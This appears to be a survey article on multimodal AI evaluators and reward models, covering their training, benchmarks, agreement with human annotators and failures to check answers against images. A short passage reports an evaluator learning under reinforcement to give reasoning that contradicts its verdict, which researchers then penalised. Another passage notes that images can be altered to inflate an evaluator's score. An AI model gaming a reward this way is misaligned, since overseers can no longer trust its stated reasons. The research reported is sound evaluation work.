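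Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, found that reinforcement alone gave poor and unstable results. So they first trained the backbone to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 200,000 pairs, then used reinforcement on the pairs GPT-4o had misjudged on its first attempt. R1-Reward scored about 10 points higher than LLaVA-Critic-R1 on VL-RewardBench with the same backbone, but it was trained on five times as many pairs, about half of them from a human-labelled dataset.

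The two teams used different algorithms, which may explain why only one of them needed the first step. R1-Reward started from an algorithm that subtracts the batch average from each reward and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. If 255 of 256 attempts succeed, the one failure gets a value of about −16, which can destabilize training. R1-Reward therefore ignores values more than three standard deviations from the average.

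Learning to grade also made the model better at answering. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 5.7% over the base model on 26 benchmarks, a relative gain equal to 3.1 points (from 54.28 to 57.38). The average includes the two grading benchmarks and leaves out two tests of operating a computer. On the other 22 benchmarks, which all test answering, the gain is still about 3 points.

Learning to answer questions did not improve grading in the same way. ThinkLite-VL, a version of the same backbone trained to answer questions by reinforcement learning, averaged 57.2% on the two grading benchmarks, below the original backbone's 61.3%. Training ThinkLite-VL to grade afterwards raised its average to 64.9%, compared with 68.1% for LLaVA-Critic-R1.

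LLaVA-Critic-R1 can also choose among its own answers. On the college-level questions in MMMU, its accuracy rose from 55.2% to 66.4% when it generated 128 answers and picked one by comparing them in pairs. Picking the most common answer instead gave 60.0%. At least one of the 128 answers was right for 95.9% of the questions, though with that many attempts at a multiple-choice question, one will often be right by luck.

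### Several grading tasks at once

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained one evaluator, MT-RL-Judge, on six yes-or-no tasks that involve grading images rather than written answers. The evaluator decides whether an image looks natural, has good technical quality, makes physical sense, matches a description (two tasks, each with its own dataset) or is safe. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model as the backbone for every evaluator.

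The evaluators had trained only on questions about a single image. In the new test, they had to choose which of two images matched a description better or was safer.

The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, which counts a rare verdict as much as a common one. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the evaluator is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds.

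| Training | Six familiar tasks, average | New format: matching | New format: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Imitation, one evaluator per task | 78.2 | – | – |
| Imitation, all tasks together | 79.9 | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement, one evaluator per task | 79.9 | – | – |
| Reinforcement, all tasks together (MT-RL-Judge) | 79.7 | 60.6 | 82.2 |

Reinforcement had no advantage over imitation on the six training tasks when both evaluators trained on all of them. MT-RL-Judge, the evaluator trained by reinforcement, came first on only two of the six and was the weakest of the four trained evaluators on safety, although Wu and colleagues write that it consistently achieved the best overall performance.

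The methods performed differently on the new format. Imitation left the evaluator worse than its untrained backbone on both tasks, and on safety it was roughly as accurate as guessing. The lack of reasoning, rather than imitation itself, may be the cause. The evaluators trained by imitation had learned to reply with a single word, while MT-RL-Judge had learned to reason first. Comparing MT-RL-Judge with an evaluator that imitated written reasoning would have been fairer.

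### New criteria and cost

Wu and colleagues used a new format but still tested matching and safety, so their results do not show whether reinforcement helps an evaluator apply a new criterion. For that, the labels probably matter more than the training method. BaseReward, LLaVA-Critic-R1 and R1-Reward all learned from overall preferences, and R1-Reward did poorly on Multi-Crit despite its reinforcement learning. UFEval, which learned by imitating judgements on separate criteria, handled new criteria fairly well.

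A scalar evaluator can also take a criterion as part of its input, but it needs training pairs in which the preferred response depends on the criterion, like those in Omni-Reward. Even then, it outputs only a number, so a user cannot see how it interpreted an unfamiliar criterion.

Training an evaluator to imitate written judgements requires an explanation for every label, usually from a teacher model. Scalar scoring and reinforcement need only the label, so developers can use human preferences recorded without reasons. Reinforcement takes more computation per example because the model has to write many judgements of each one. Wu and colleagues used 20 per prompt. For R1-Reward, imitation took about 8 hours on four H800 processors and reinforcement took 12.

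Once an evaluator is trained, scalar scoring takes by far the least computation. To score eight answers to one question, BaseReward runs eight times and generates no text. R1-Reward compares every answer with every other in both orders, which takes 56 written judgements. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues used each evaluator to supply rewards for training another model, they found that much of the time with R1-Reward was spent waiting for its judgements. Running R1-Reward 15 times and taking the majority judgement raised its accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.9% to 76.5%, but took 15 times the computation.

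Scalar scoring is the sensible choice for grading millions of answers by one fixed standard. An evaluator that writes its judgements makes more sense when the criteria change often or when people need to check individual verdicts.

### Whether the written reason explains the verdict

Reading an evaluator's reasons helps to check its verdict only if the two are connected. During reinforcement, Zhang, Lu and colleagues often saw the model reason that response 2 was better and then choose response 1. The reward depended only on the verdict and the format, so when bad reasoning happened to precede a correct verdict, training reinforced both.

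To prevent this, they had another model check whether the reasoning and the verdict agreed, and changed the reward to

R = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term is 1 or 0. A correct verdict in the right format earns 2.0 if the reasoning supports it and 1.5 if it doesn't. A wrong verdict earns 0.5 either way, so the evaluator gains nothing by giving reasoning that supports a wrong verdict.

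Models trained to answer questions have the same problem. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that they often give a correct final answer after reasoning that supports a different one. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) finds that rewarding only the final answer encourages such mismatches on multiple-choice questions about images.

Even when the reasoning and the verdict agree, something else may have produced the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this by prompting five text-only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to compare summaries. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program, then swapped only the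 labels. The evaluators changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the verdict stayed the same. This range is doubtful because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by their formula, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should score lower. The prompts also asked for the verdict before the explanation, and evaluators that reason first may behave differently.

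Adding a list of criteria to the prompt hardly helped, and 76% to 82% of verdicts still changed when the labels did. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when the evaluators first had to write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone. Part of this improvement came from ties, because an evaluator that has called two summaries equal has less reason to change its verdict. With the notes, the evaluators called 82% to 94% of the near-identical pairs equal, while with the basic prompt they almost never did.

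## How closely do evaluators agree with people?

In published results, evaluators' agreement with people ranges from barely better than chance to as close as the agreement between two people. Some of this variation comes from differences in model strength. The rest depends on what researchers ask the evaluator to decide and how they choose the test items, so a single percentage can overstate or understate agreement.

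### The standard tests

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had evaluators score single answers, compare pairs of answers and rank batches of them. The models of the time came close to human judgement on pairs but departed from it on scores and batches. GPT-4o showed a similar split in the LLaVA-Critic team's tests. It ordered 73.6% of pairs correctly when it compared the answers directly. Its scores had a correlation of 0.439 with human scores, which would put about 64% of pairs in the right order if both sets of scores followed a bell curve.

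*Multimodal RewardBench*, from February 2025, has 5,211 pairs of answers to prompts with images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest scores at the time, both 72.0%, and GPT-4o scored 71.5%. The table gives the range of these three models' scores in each area.

| Area | Pairs | What settled the right choice | Three best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, one correct | 623 | Three annotators | 63–64% |
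| Long answers, equally correct | 654 | Three annotators' preference | 68–69% |
| College-level knowledge | 630 | Answer key, reasoning checked by experts | 66–74% |
| Mathematics | 514 | Answer key, reasoning checked by experts | 68–69% |
| Code | 582 | Existing labels or a program | 56–65% |
| Social bias | 508 | A fixed rule | 75–95% |
| Hateful memes | 500 | Existing labels | 58–61% |
| Short questions about images | 1,200 | Answer key | 86–87% |

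Annotators chose between the two answers only in the first two areas, which make up about a quarter of the pairs. For knowledge and mathematics, experts checked the reasoning behind each correct answer and threw out about 40% of the samples for flawed reasoning. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether an evaluator can recognise a correct answer. On the 654 pairs that test preference alone, Llama 3.2 90B scored 68.4%, level with the three leaders, but it was nine or ten points behind them overall.

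The bias questions are a poor test. A typical one shows a person and asks whether they are rich or poor, and the right answer is always "unclear". An evaluator can therefore get nearly all of these questions right or nearly all of them wrong depending on whether it leans towards that kind of answer, for any reason. Scores for the eight models tested ran from 20.1% to 94.5%. Li and colleagues attribute scores in this area to answer length. They also note that the public release omits the hateful memes, which raises GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.5% to 72.8%, so small differences between papers may come from the version used.

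Scores have risen since then. As of February 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Wizwand's leaderboard of published results, *Multimodal Reward Modeling on Multimodal RewardBench*, with 85.4%. EGT, a 7-billion-parameter model, had 84.3%, about two points more than R1-Reward. Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with stronger models, so the best available evaluator probably does better. An evaluator can score well here and still be poor at applying separate criteria, as R1-Reward was on Xiong and colleagues' Multi-Crit.

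*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the original benchmark, with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. Three tasks involve generated images, so the evaluator has to judge pictures as well as text. The fourth covers reasoning about images.

| Evaluator | Text to image | Image editing | Text mixed with images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
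| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B (open) | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |

GPT-4o, which supplied the training labels for several of the evaluators in earlier sections, is barely better than guessing on reasoning. Some of the errors there reflect a preference for answers with images. When only one of the two answers included images, GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time if that answer was the better one and 38.9% of the time if it wasn't. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller gap of 17.9 points. On a subset with text-only answers, GPT-5 chose correctly 83.8% of the time.

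Trained evaluators scored lower than the strongest general models. On text-to-image generation, UnifiedReward scored 59.8%, which was 9.4 points above its backbone but below the untrained Qwen3-VL 32B. Hu and colleagues suspect that such evaluators were trained on images from older generators and are less accurate on images from newer ones. If so, trained evaluators need new data as the models they grade improve.

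The newest results cover only the text-to-image task. Wizwand's *Human Preference Agreement on MM-RewardBench2 T2I* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.1% in May 2026, and at 78.9% with an added method called ARR. The increase from Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4% to 75.1% is too small to mean much, because an accuracy near 75% on 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. Close results are also hard to separate on the older benchmark, which Li and colleagues calculate would need 13 times as many pairs to distinguish their evaluator from GPT-4o.

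### Four checks against human annotators

Researchers who rely on an evaluator in their own studies often have people grade a sample of the same outputs. Four studies from 2026 did this and got very different results.

*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models that combine several reference pictures into one image, for example by putting the jacket from one photograph on a person from another. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task, then answered them for each generated image. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies the cultural values that generated images convey, such as whether a classroom scene presents teacher and students as equals.

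*Beyond Accuracy* (Noe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to grade explanations of UK traffic signs, many of which were partly covered. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for answers that describe politically sensitive photographs in ways that favour the Chinese government's official account, such as describing the 1989 Tank Man photograph as a military parade. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each graded all 21,708 answers in that study.

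The table compares the evaluators' agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 correct for chance agreement and equal 1 when agreement is perfect. The three measures estimate chance agreement differently, so only large gaps between their values are meaningful.

| Study | Decision | Human sample | Evaluator with people | People with each other |
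|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Does the image meet this checklist item? | 5,924 decisions, five annotators each | Kappa 0.64 | Alpha 0.88 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Does the image support this value? | 720 decisions on 60 images, three annotators each | Kappa 0.65 | Alpha 0.62 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Which image expresses the value more strongly? | 60 pairs, three annotators each | Kappa 0.12–0.30 | Kappa 0.30 |
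| Noe and colleagues | How good is the explanation, from 0 to 10? | 49 answers, one annotator | Correlation 0.81 | – |
| Noe and colleagues | Does it mean the same as the reference? | 49 answers, one annotator | Kappa 0.38 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Does the answer favour the official account? | 200 answers, three experts each | Found 44–46% of cases | AC1 0.39 |

### Concrete questions and matters of degree

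Checklists work well when each question is about something visible, such as whether the jacket has the same buttons as in the reference picture. In Zheng and colleagues' sample, Gemini 3 Pro matched the majority of five annotators on 85.3% of the questions. GPT-5.4 and Doubao 1.8 did about as well, and the open Qwen3-VL 32B reached 80.0%. However, Gemini's kappa of 0.64 implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. The annotators agreed with one another far more closely than with Gemini, so the remaining errors come mostly from the evaluator rather than from unclear questions. Five other auditors checked 2,962 of the questions and found only 1.25% of them wrong, ambiguous or unanswerable.

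Lyu and colleagues asked both whether an image supports a value and how strongly. To answer the first question, three models list visible evidence, such as a teacher leaning towards a student who is speaking. Three models then check whether each item is in the image and supports the value, and the majority decides. The result matched the human majority on 84.2% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.65.

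Agreement dropped sharply when the question was which of two images expresses a value more strongly. The best evaluator, Gemini, had a kappa of 0.30 with the human majority, and the other two had 0.14 and 0.12. Most of the disagreement came from evaluators choosing an image when people saw no meaningful difference. The human majority called 30 of the 60 pairs about the same, while the evaluators' majority called only five the same. When people did choose an image, the evaluators' majority chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases.

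The comparison is imperfect because only the presence test used the elaborate evidence-checking procedure. Its annotators also worked through the evidence that the models had listed, which probably raised agreement, since people and evaluators were considering the same candidates. When Lyu and colleagues compared the evaluator's decisions with human reviews of a different list, which models had generated from the prompt without the image, kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.45.

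The traffic-sign study seems to show the opposite, since the 0-to-10 scores did better than the yes-or-no verdicts. But the yes-or-no question was whether an explanation means the same as the reference, which is a matter of degree with a cut-off. For example, one reference tells drivers to slow down enough to stop immediately, while a system's answer advised them to reduce speed and proceed with caution. A person could reasonably accept the answer as having the same everyday meaning, or reject it for leaving out the need to stop.

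GPT-4o set a much stricter cut-off than the annotator. The two disagreed on 17 of the 49 answers, and each time the annotator accepted the answer and GPT-4o rejected it. The correlation of 0.81 doesn't reflect this difference in strictness.

The sample also affected both figures. Noe and colleagues deliberately included 12 answers that GPT-4o had scored above 7 but rejected as not equivalent. A person was likely to disagree with these rejections, so the kappa of 0.38 probably understates agreement on ordinary answers. But the answers ranged from perfect identifications to guesses about almost invisible signs, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. With 49 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.69 to 0.89. The only annotator was the paper's first author, who had also written the grading rubric.

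The framing question in Yang and colleagues' study is also yes-or-no, but it requires even more interpretation. When Claude Opus 4.7 marked an answer as favouring the official account, the majority of the three experts agreed 86% of the time. For GPT-5.5 the figure was 95%. But Claude found only 44% of the answers that the experts had marked, and GPT-5.5 found 46%. If the same rates hold for the whole collection, the experts would have marked about twice as many answers as either evaluator did. Agreement with the experts was 89.2% across all five questions in the study, but these include easy ones, such as whether the model had refused, so the pooled figure doesn't show how weak the result on framing was.

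Lyu and colleagues' evaluator also missed more cases than it wrongly reported. People confirmed 187 of the 202 cases in which it found support for a value, but it missed 99 of the 286 cases that people found. An evaluator that requires firm evidence can be trusted fairly well when it reports a problem, but much less when it reports none. Statistical correction with human labels can adjust the overall rate but can't identify which answers the evaluator missed.

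Putting a question in yes-or-no form therefore helps only if most people would draw the line between yes and no in the same place. In the traffic sign example, the person and the evaluator would probably agree more closely if asked whether the explanation mentions being able to stop immediately, rather than whether the two texts are equivalent.

### Single items and overall comparisons

Evaluators that disagree with people about many individual items can still get the main comparisons right. Zheng and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.86 between Gemini 3 Pro and people, and a Pearson correlation of 0.64. The two measures are always equal for yes-or-no verdicts, so the 0.86 must have been computed on something else, most likely scores averaged over many questions.

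The models' ranking depended little on the evaluator where the gaps between scores were large. GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 ranked first, second and third whether the evaluator was Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.4. The next three models scored within 1.3 points of one another under Gemini, and their order changed under GPT-5.4.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison of groups of models, both evaluators and the human experts judged that models from China favoured the official account more often than the other models did. The size of the difference was less certain. The rate for models from China was 3.2 times that of the other models by Claude Opus 4.7's judgments, but 1.6 times by those of GPT-5.5 and the human majority. Missing half the cases would not change this ratio if an evaluator missed the same share in each group, but Claude evidently missed different shares.

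Evaluators were less accurate on pairs from a single model, as on M-JudgeBench. On Hu and colleagues' text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro was right 79.7% of the time when the images came from different models and 70.4% when they came from the same one. This matters for training because a reward model usually has to choose among several attempts by the same model. Imperfect choices can still help. When GPT-5 picked the best of eight answers from GPT-4o on a visual reasoning test, accuracy rose from 32% to 45%.

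### When evaluators agree with each other

Agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence that a verdict is right when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two evaluators are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time, and 94% of those shared verdicts are right. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time, even though someone who sees only the verdicts would trust them more than the independent pair.

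In the strength comparisons, the evaluators agreed with one another more than they agreed with people. The three evaluators agreed with one another on 74% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.55, while the annotators agreed with one another on 54%, with a kappa of 0.30. The evaluators' majority verdict had a kappa of only 0.15 with the human majority, half of Gemini's alone. Adding the other two evaluators lowered agreement with people because both rarely declared a tie.

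Having one evaluator judge the same pair repeatedly helps little, because it mostly repeats its mistakes. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over nine judgements would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 90%. When Hu and colleagues tried nine votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 71.3% to 72.5%, the largest gain of any model, and the Qwen3-VL models did not improve at all.

Researchers sometimes choose a grading method because it makes evaluators agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues found much higher agreement among four evaluators with checklists than with 0-to-10 scores, so the choice of evaluator matters less with checklists. It is harder to establish whether checklists also improve agreement with people, because the available figures are different measures of different kinds of judgement. Gemini 3 Pro's 0-to-10 scores had an alpha of 0.59 with human scores, and its checklist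 answers had a kappa of 0.64 with human answers.

### When people disagree with each other

Human verdicts contain errors too, and this limits the score that even a perfect evaluator can get. Suppose each of three annotators independently finds the correct answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Their majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

An evaluator that never made a mistake would match this majority on about 90% of questions and a single annotator on 80%. Agreement on scores has a similar limit. If two people's scores correlate at 0.5 because each person adds random error to the same underlying judgement, an evaluator whose scores matched that judgement exactly would correlate with either person at √0.5, or about 0.71.

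Gemini's kappa of 0.30 on the strength of values is poor, but two annotators agreed with each other no better. Gemini was probably still somewhat worse than a typical annotator, because it was compared with the majority of three annotators, which is less noisy than one person's judgment. On checklists, people agreed at 0.88, so human disagreement explains very little of the evaluator's shortfall.

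Questions of interpretation may have no correct answer. The three experts in Yang and colleagues' study agreed closely on whether a model had refused to answer (AC1 of 0.97), but much less on whether an answer favoured the official account (0.39). One expert must also have said no in some of the cases that the evaluators "missed". A majority vote turns such a split into a firm label, and the test then counts an evaluator that agreed with the minority as wrong.

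Better instructions can reduce disagreement among annotators. In pilot work for *Multimodal RewardBench*, annotators disagreed about details such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers told them to consider only major errors and omissions, the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. The instruction also narrowed what "correct" meant, so an evaluator not given that instruction could be marked wrong for counting small errors.

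The other common remedy is to discard disputed items. *Multimodal RewardBench* leaves out preference pairs on which three annotators gave three different verdicts or the majority called a tie. Hu and colleagues went further in the three tasks with generated images, dropping pairs whose ratings were far apart or averaged near the middle of the scale. They kept about half of the 5,900 pairs that people had rated. As expected after this filtering, annotators agreed on 95.6% of the remaining pairs.

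Before the human ratings, they had also removed easy pairs, on which at least 90% of the verdicts from nine models agreed. This made the test harder for evaluators, and later dropping the half that annotators disputed made people look more consistent. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro's 76% and the annotators' 95.6% is therefore probably wider than it would be on a random sample of outputs. Nobody can measure Gemini's accuracy on the disputed half, because those pairs have no agreed answer.

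## Does the evaluator check the answer against the image?

Some disagreements between evaluators and people are matters of opinion, but an answer that calls a blue bus red is wrong, and an evaluator that receives the image should mark it down. Evaluators often give such answers high scores anyway because the writing is fluent and the details are plausible.

### VL-RewardBench

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs of answers in three parts. The general part has 183 pairs of answers to everyday requests. The hallucination part has 749 pairs, in which one answer typically describes something the image does not show. The reasoning part has 318 pairs of answers to mathematics and college-level questions.

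For the first two parts, the researchers took pairs from existing datasets and had four small VLMs judge each pair three times. They kept the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong. People then checked the labels and removed unclear cases, which left 932. For the reasoning part, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote new answers, and the researchers paired those of similar length. GPT-4o drafted the preferences and people checked them, but no small models filtered these pairs.

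The researchers conclude that evaluators fail mostly at perception rather than reasoning. GPT-4o mini, for example, was wrong on 67.9% of the pairs that tested whether an object was in the image, while the average error rate on the reasoning part was 41.8%.

This comparison is unfair because the perception pairs, unlike the reasoning pairs, were selected for having been misjudged by small models. Qwen2-VL 7B was one of the four models used for this filtering, so its very low score on hallucination was almost guaranteed. An error rate of 41.8% is also not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The table shows accuracy on each part. Its results for Skywork-VL-Reward, a later trained evaluator, come from *Learning What Matters* (2026).

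| Evaluator | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 31.6% | 19.1% | 51.1% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 38.1% | 32.8% | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 67.2% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward 7B | 65.8% | 79.8% | 60.9% | 73.0% |

GPT-4o did slightly better on reasoning than on hallucination, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Skywork-VL-Reward did worse. Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks, so the benchmark's results apply more to hard cases than to ordinary ones.

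Scores have risen since 2024. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested evaluators on a multilingual version of part of the benchmark. GPT-5 scored 81.7% in English and at least 80.6% in each of the other 24 languages, while LLaVA-Critic 7B scored below 50%. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5, so the best evaluators probably do better now. Among trained evaluators, the best from Li, Fan and colleagues reached 72.4% in October 2026, and one in *Rationale Matters* (2026) reached 75.2%.

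The evaluator in *Rationale Matters* scored 93.1% on hallucination. Given its overall score, it would have scored only about 48% on the rest, unless the two figures were calculated differently. The hallucination pairs come from three public datasets that developers also use for training, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with them. However, training does not always help, since UFEval lost accuracy on the hallucination pairs.

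### When the evaluator believes the answer

An evaluator can accept a false description because it misreads the image, or accept it despite reading the image correctly. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, call both failures perceptual judgement bias and measure them separately.

They started with correct answers and had a strong VLM, such as GPT-5, write two false versions of each. Suppose a picture shows four red cubes and two blue ones, and the question is how many more cubes are red than blue:

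| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | There are four red cubes and two blue ones, so two more are red. |
| Visual detail altered | There are five red cubes and two blue ones, so three more are red. |
| Visual detail and reasoning altered | There are five red cubes and two blue ones, so four more are red. |

An evaluator can reject the third answer by checking the subtraction. It can reject the second only by looking at the picture.

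To make these versions, the VLM first confirmed that the original answer was correct. It then listed three to six visible details that mattered to the question but did not appear in it, such as colours, counts or positions. Finally, it rewrote the answer in the same format with some of those details changed. The researchers discarded any version that still reached the correct result.

The researchers then tested whether evaluators preferred the correct answer to the one with only a visual error. When an evaluator chose wrongly, they asked it a direct question about the image. If it answered incorrectly, they counted the mistake as a misreading of the image, and if it answered correctly, they concluded that it had relied on the answer's description instead of its own reading.

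| Evaluator | Correct choice | Wrong, misread the image | Wrong, could read the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge 7B, trained as an evaluator on text | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge 7B after the new training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Evaluators that could answer the direct question made more than half of the mistakes. Some of those direct answers may have been lucky guesses, but the result suggests that better vision alone would not solve the problem. Accuracy was higher, above 80%, when the false answer also contained a reasoning error.

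Park and colleagues used the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO to train evaluators on about 3,000 sets of three answers. A ranking scores 1 if it puts the correct answer first, the one with only a visual error second and the one with both errors last. Each swap of neighbouring answers needed to correct the order deducts a third of a point, and a badly formatted reply scores 0. One weakness is that ranking the answer with only a visual error above the correct one lowers the score no more than swapping the two wrong answers.

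The gains were smaller on ordinary answers with human labels. Accuracy on pairs, excluding ties, rose from 62.3% to 64.5% for Flex-Judge and from 66.3% to 69.1% for Qwen3-VL 4B. GPT-4o scored 73.6%. Qwen3-VL also got better at ranking batches of answers. The distance between its rankings and the human ones, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 0.498 to 0.444, the 11% improvement the researchers report.

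They also report that training raised Flex-Judge's correlation with human scores by 15%, from 0.404 to 0.466, and describe this as comparable to GPT-4o's 0.439. However, their Flex-Judge results for the 14 separate tasks average only 0.30 before training and 0.35 after, while GPT-4o's average 0.439, as reported. The relative gain is about the same either way, but the task results do not support the claim that the trained evaluator matches GPT-4o.

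Most of the improvement may come from reinforcement learning on ordinary preference pairs rather than from the altered answers. With 10,000 training samples in each condition, ordinary pairs raised Flex-Judge's accuracy from 62.3% to 64.1%. Using altered answers instead gave 64.4%, and rewarding the full ranking gave 64.8%.

People can also alter an image to raise an evaluator's score, which is a particular risk when whoever benefits from the score supplies the image.

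### Charts and scientific figures

Charts leave little room for a plausible guess, because one misplaced label can change what they mean. Prometheus-Vision had trouble with them, and newer general models still make serious grading errors. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, had GPT-4o grade descriptions of bar charts, line plots and pie charts from research papers. It received the figure, an expert's description and a checklist of 11 to 15 features. A program then converted the errors it found into a score:

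score = max(0, 100 − 100 × P / (5N))

P is the total penalty and N is the number of checklist items. A major factual error or omission adds 5 to the penalty, and a minor one adds 2. On a 14-item checklist, one major error and one minor omission add up to 7 out of 70, for a score of 90.

Human annotators scored 120 of the descriptions, written by four models about 30 figures. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.68 and were 15 points lower on average. Two people scored 39 of these descriptions, and their scores correlated at 0.92, so unclear rules do not explain much of the gap between GPT-4o and the annotators. Mistral Large 3 did better as the evaluator, with a correlation of 0.80 and scores 9.8 points below the human ones.

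GPT-4o graded some models more harshly than others. Its scores were 25.6 points lower than people's for GPT-5.2 but only 9.4 points lower for Gemma 3 27B, which narrowed the gap between the two models by about 16 points. Oamen and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.80 for the four models, which means that two neighbouring models changed places, yet they write that the differences in harshness do not alter the ranking.

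The next table shows how many of the 120 descriptions people and GPT-4o marked for several kinds of error.

| Error | Marked by people | Marked by GPT-4o | Marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 55 | 80 | 47 |
| Missing visual feature | 11 | 110 | 11 |
| Missing statement of the chart's purpose | 1 | 79 | 1 |
| Invented content | 30 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-4o flagged only two of the 30 descriptions that people had marked for invented content, a recall of 0.07. Much of its harshness came from penalising omissions that people did not mind. The checklist may have contributed to both problems, since it directs attention to what a description should include. The recall may understate how many inventions GPT-4o penalised, because it could have marked some under another heading, such as a wrong number.

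A good description score is also weak evidence of how a model behaves when it can't see something. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 91.6, but when the researchers blurred a label that couldn't be inferred from the rest of the figure and asked about it, GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer 96% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.2, expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2.

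Small open models are cheaper and can run on a company's own computers, which matters when its charts are confidential. In *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of them, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on judging answers and captions about charts. LLaVA-Critic 7B did best, choosing the same answer as two larger evaluators, GPT-4o and the largest LLaVA-Critic, in 77% to 80% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Two models scored zero, mainly because they didn't follow the instructions or the required output format, so their scores don't show how well they read charts.

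These figures measure agreement with other evaluators, and the human check was small. Two of the paper's authors rated 100 responses, and their ratings differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 0.93 points on a 5-point scale and from the larger LLaVA-Critic's by 0.81. These differences are large for a 5-point scale, although Laskar and colleagues describe the result as high correlation. If human ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, giving every response a 3 would be off by only 1.2 points on average.

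The small evaluators also had more trouble with factual correctness than with other criteria. In one comparison, on captions about how a chart is constructed, nine of the ten evaluators were further from the larger LLaVA-Critic's scores on factual correctness than on informativeness or relevance. The differences between criteria were not statistically significant, but the pattern is what one would expect if the evaluators were not checking the chart closely, since a caption can seem informative and relevant without being true.

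### Small facts and gated scores

One alternative is to list the facts in an image beforehand, so that the evaluator only has to look for them in the answer. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, wrote 10,718 yes-or-no criteria for 1,038 detailed images, including photographs, documents, charts and screenshots. (The conference abstract for *PerceptionRubrics* gives the number as over 12,000.)

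Three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 1.8, described each image, then ranked and rewrote one another's descriptions. The researchers discarded images on which the models could not agree, and people checked the remaining descriptions, which average 770 words. Gemini 3 Pro then turned each description into two kinds of criteria. About four per image cover essential facts that every answer must get right. About six more cover details that VLMs had got wrong in practice.

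The evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B, receives the answer and the criteria but not the image. This prevents errors from misreading the image, but it also leaves false statements undetected unless a criterion covers them. For example, an answer that describes a nonexistent dog in the background would receive no penalty unless a criterion ruled the dog out.

An ordinary average lets correct details make up for a serious mistake. Wei and colleagues use a gate instead:

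score = G × (detail criteria met / all detail criteria)

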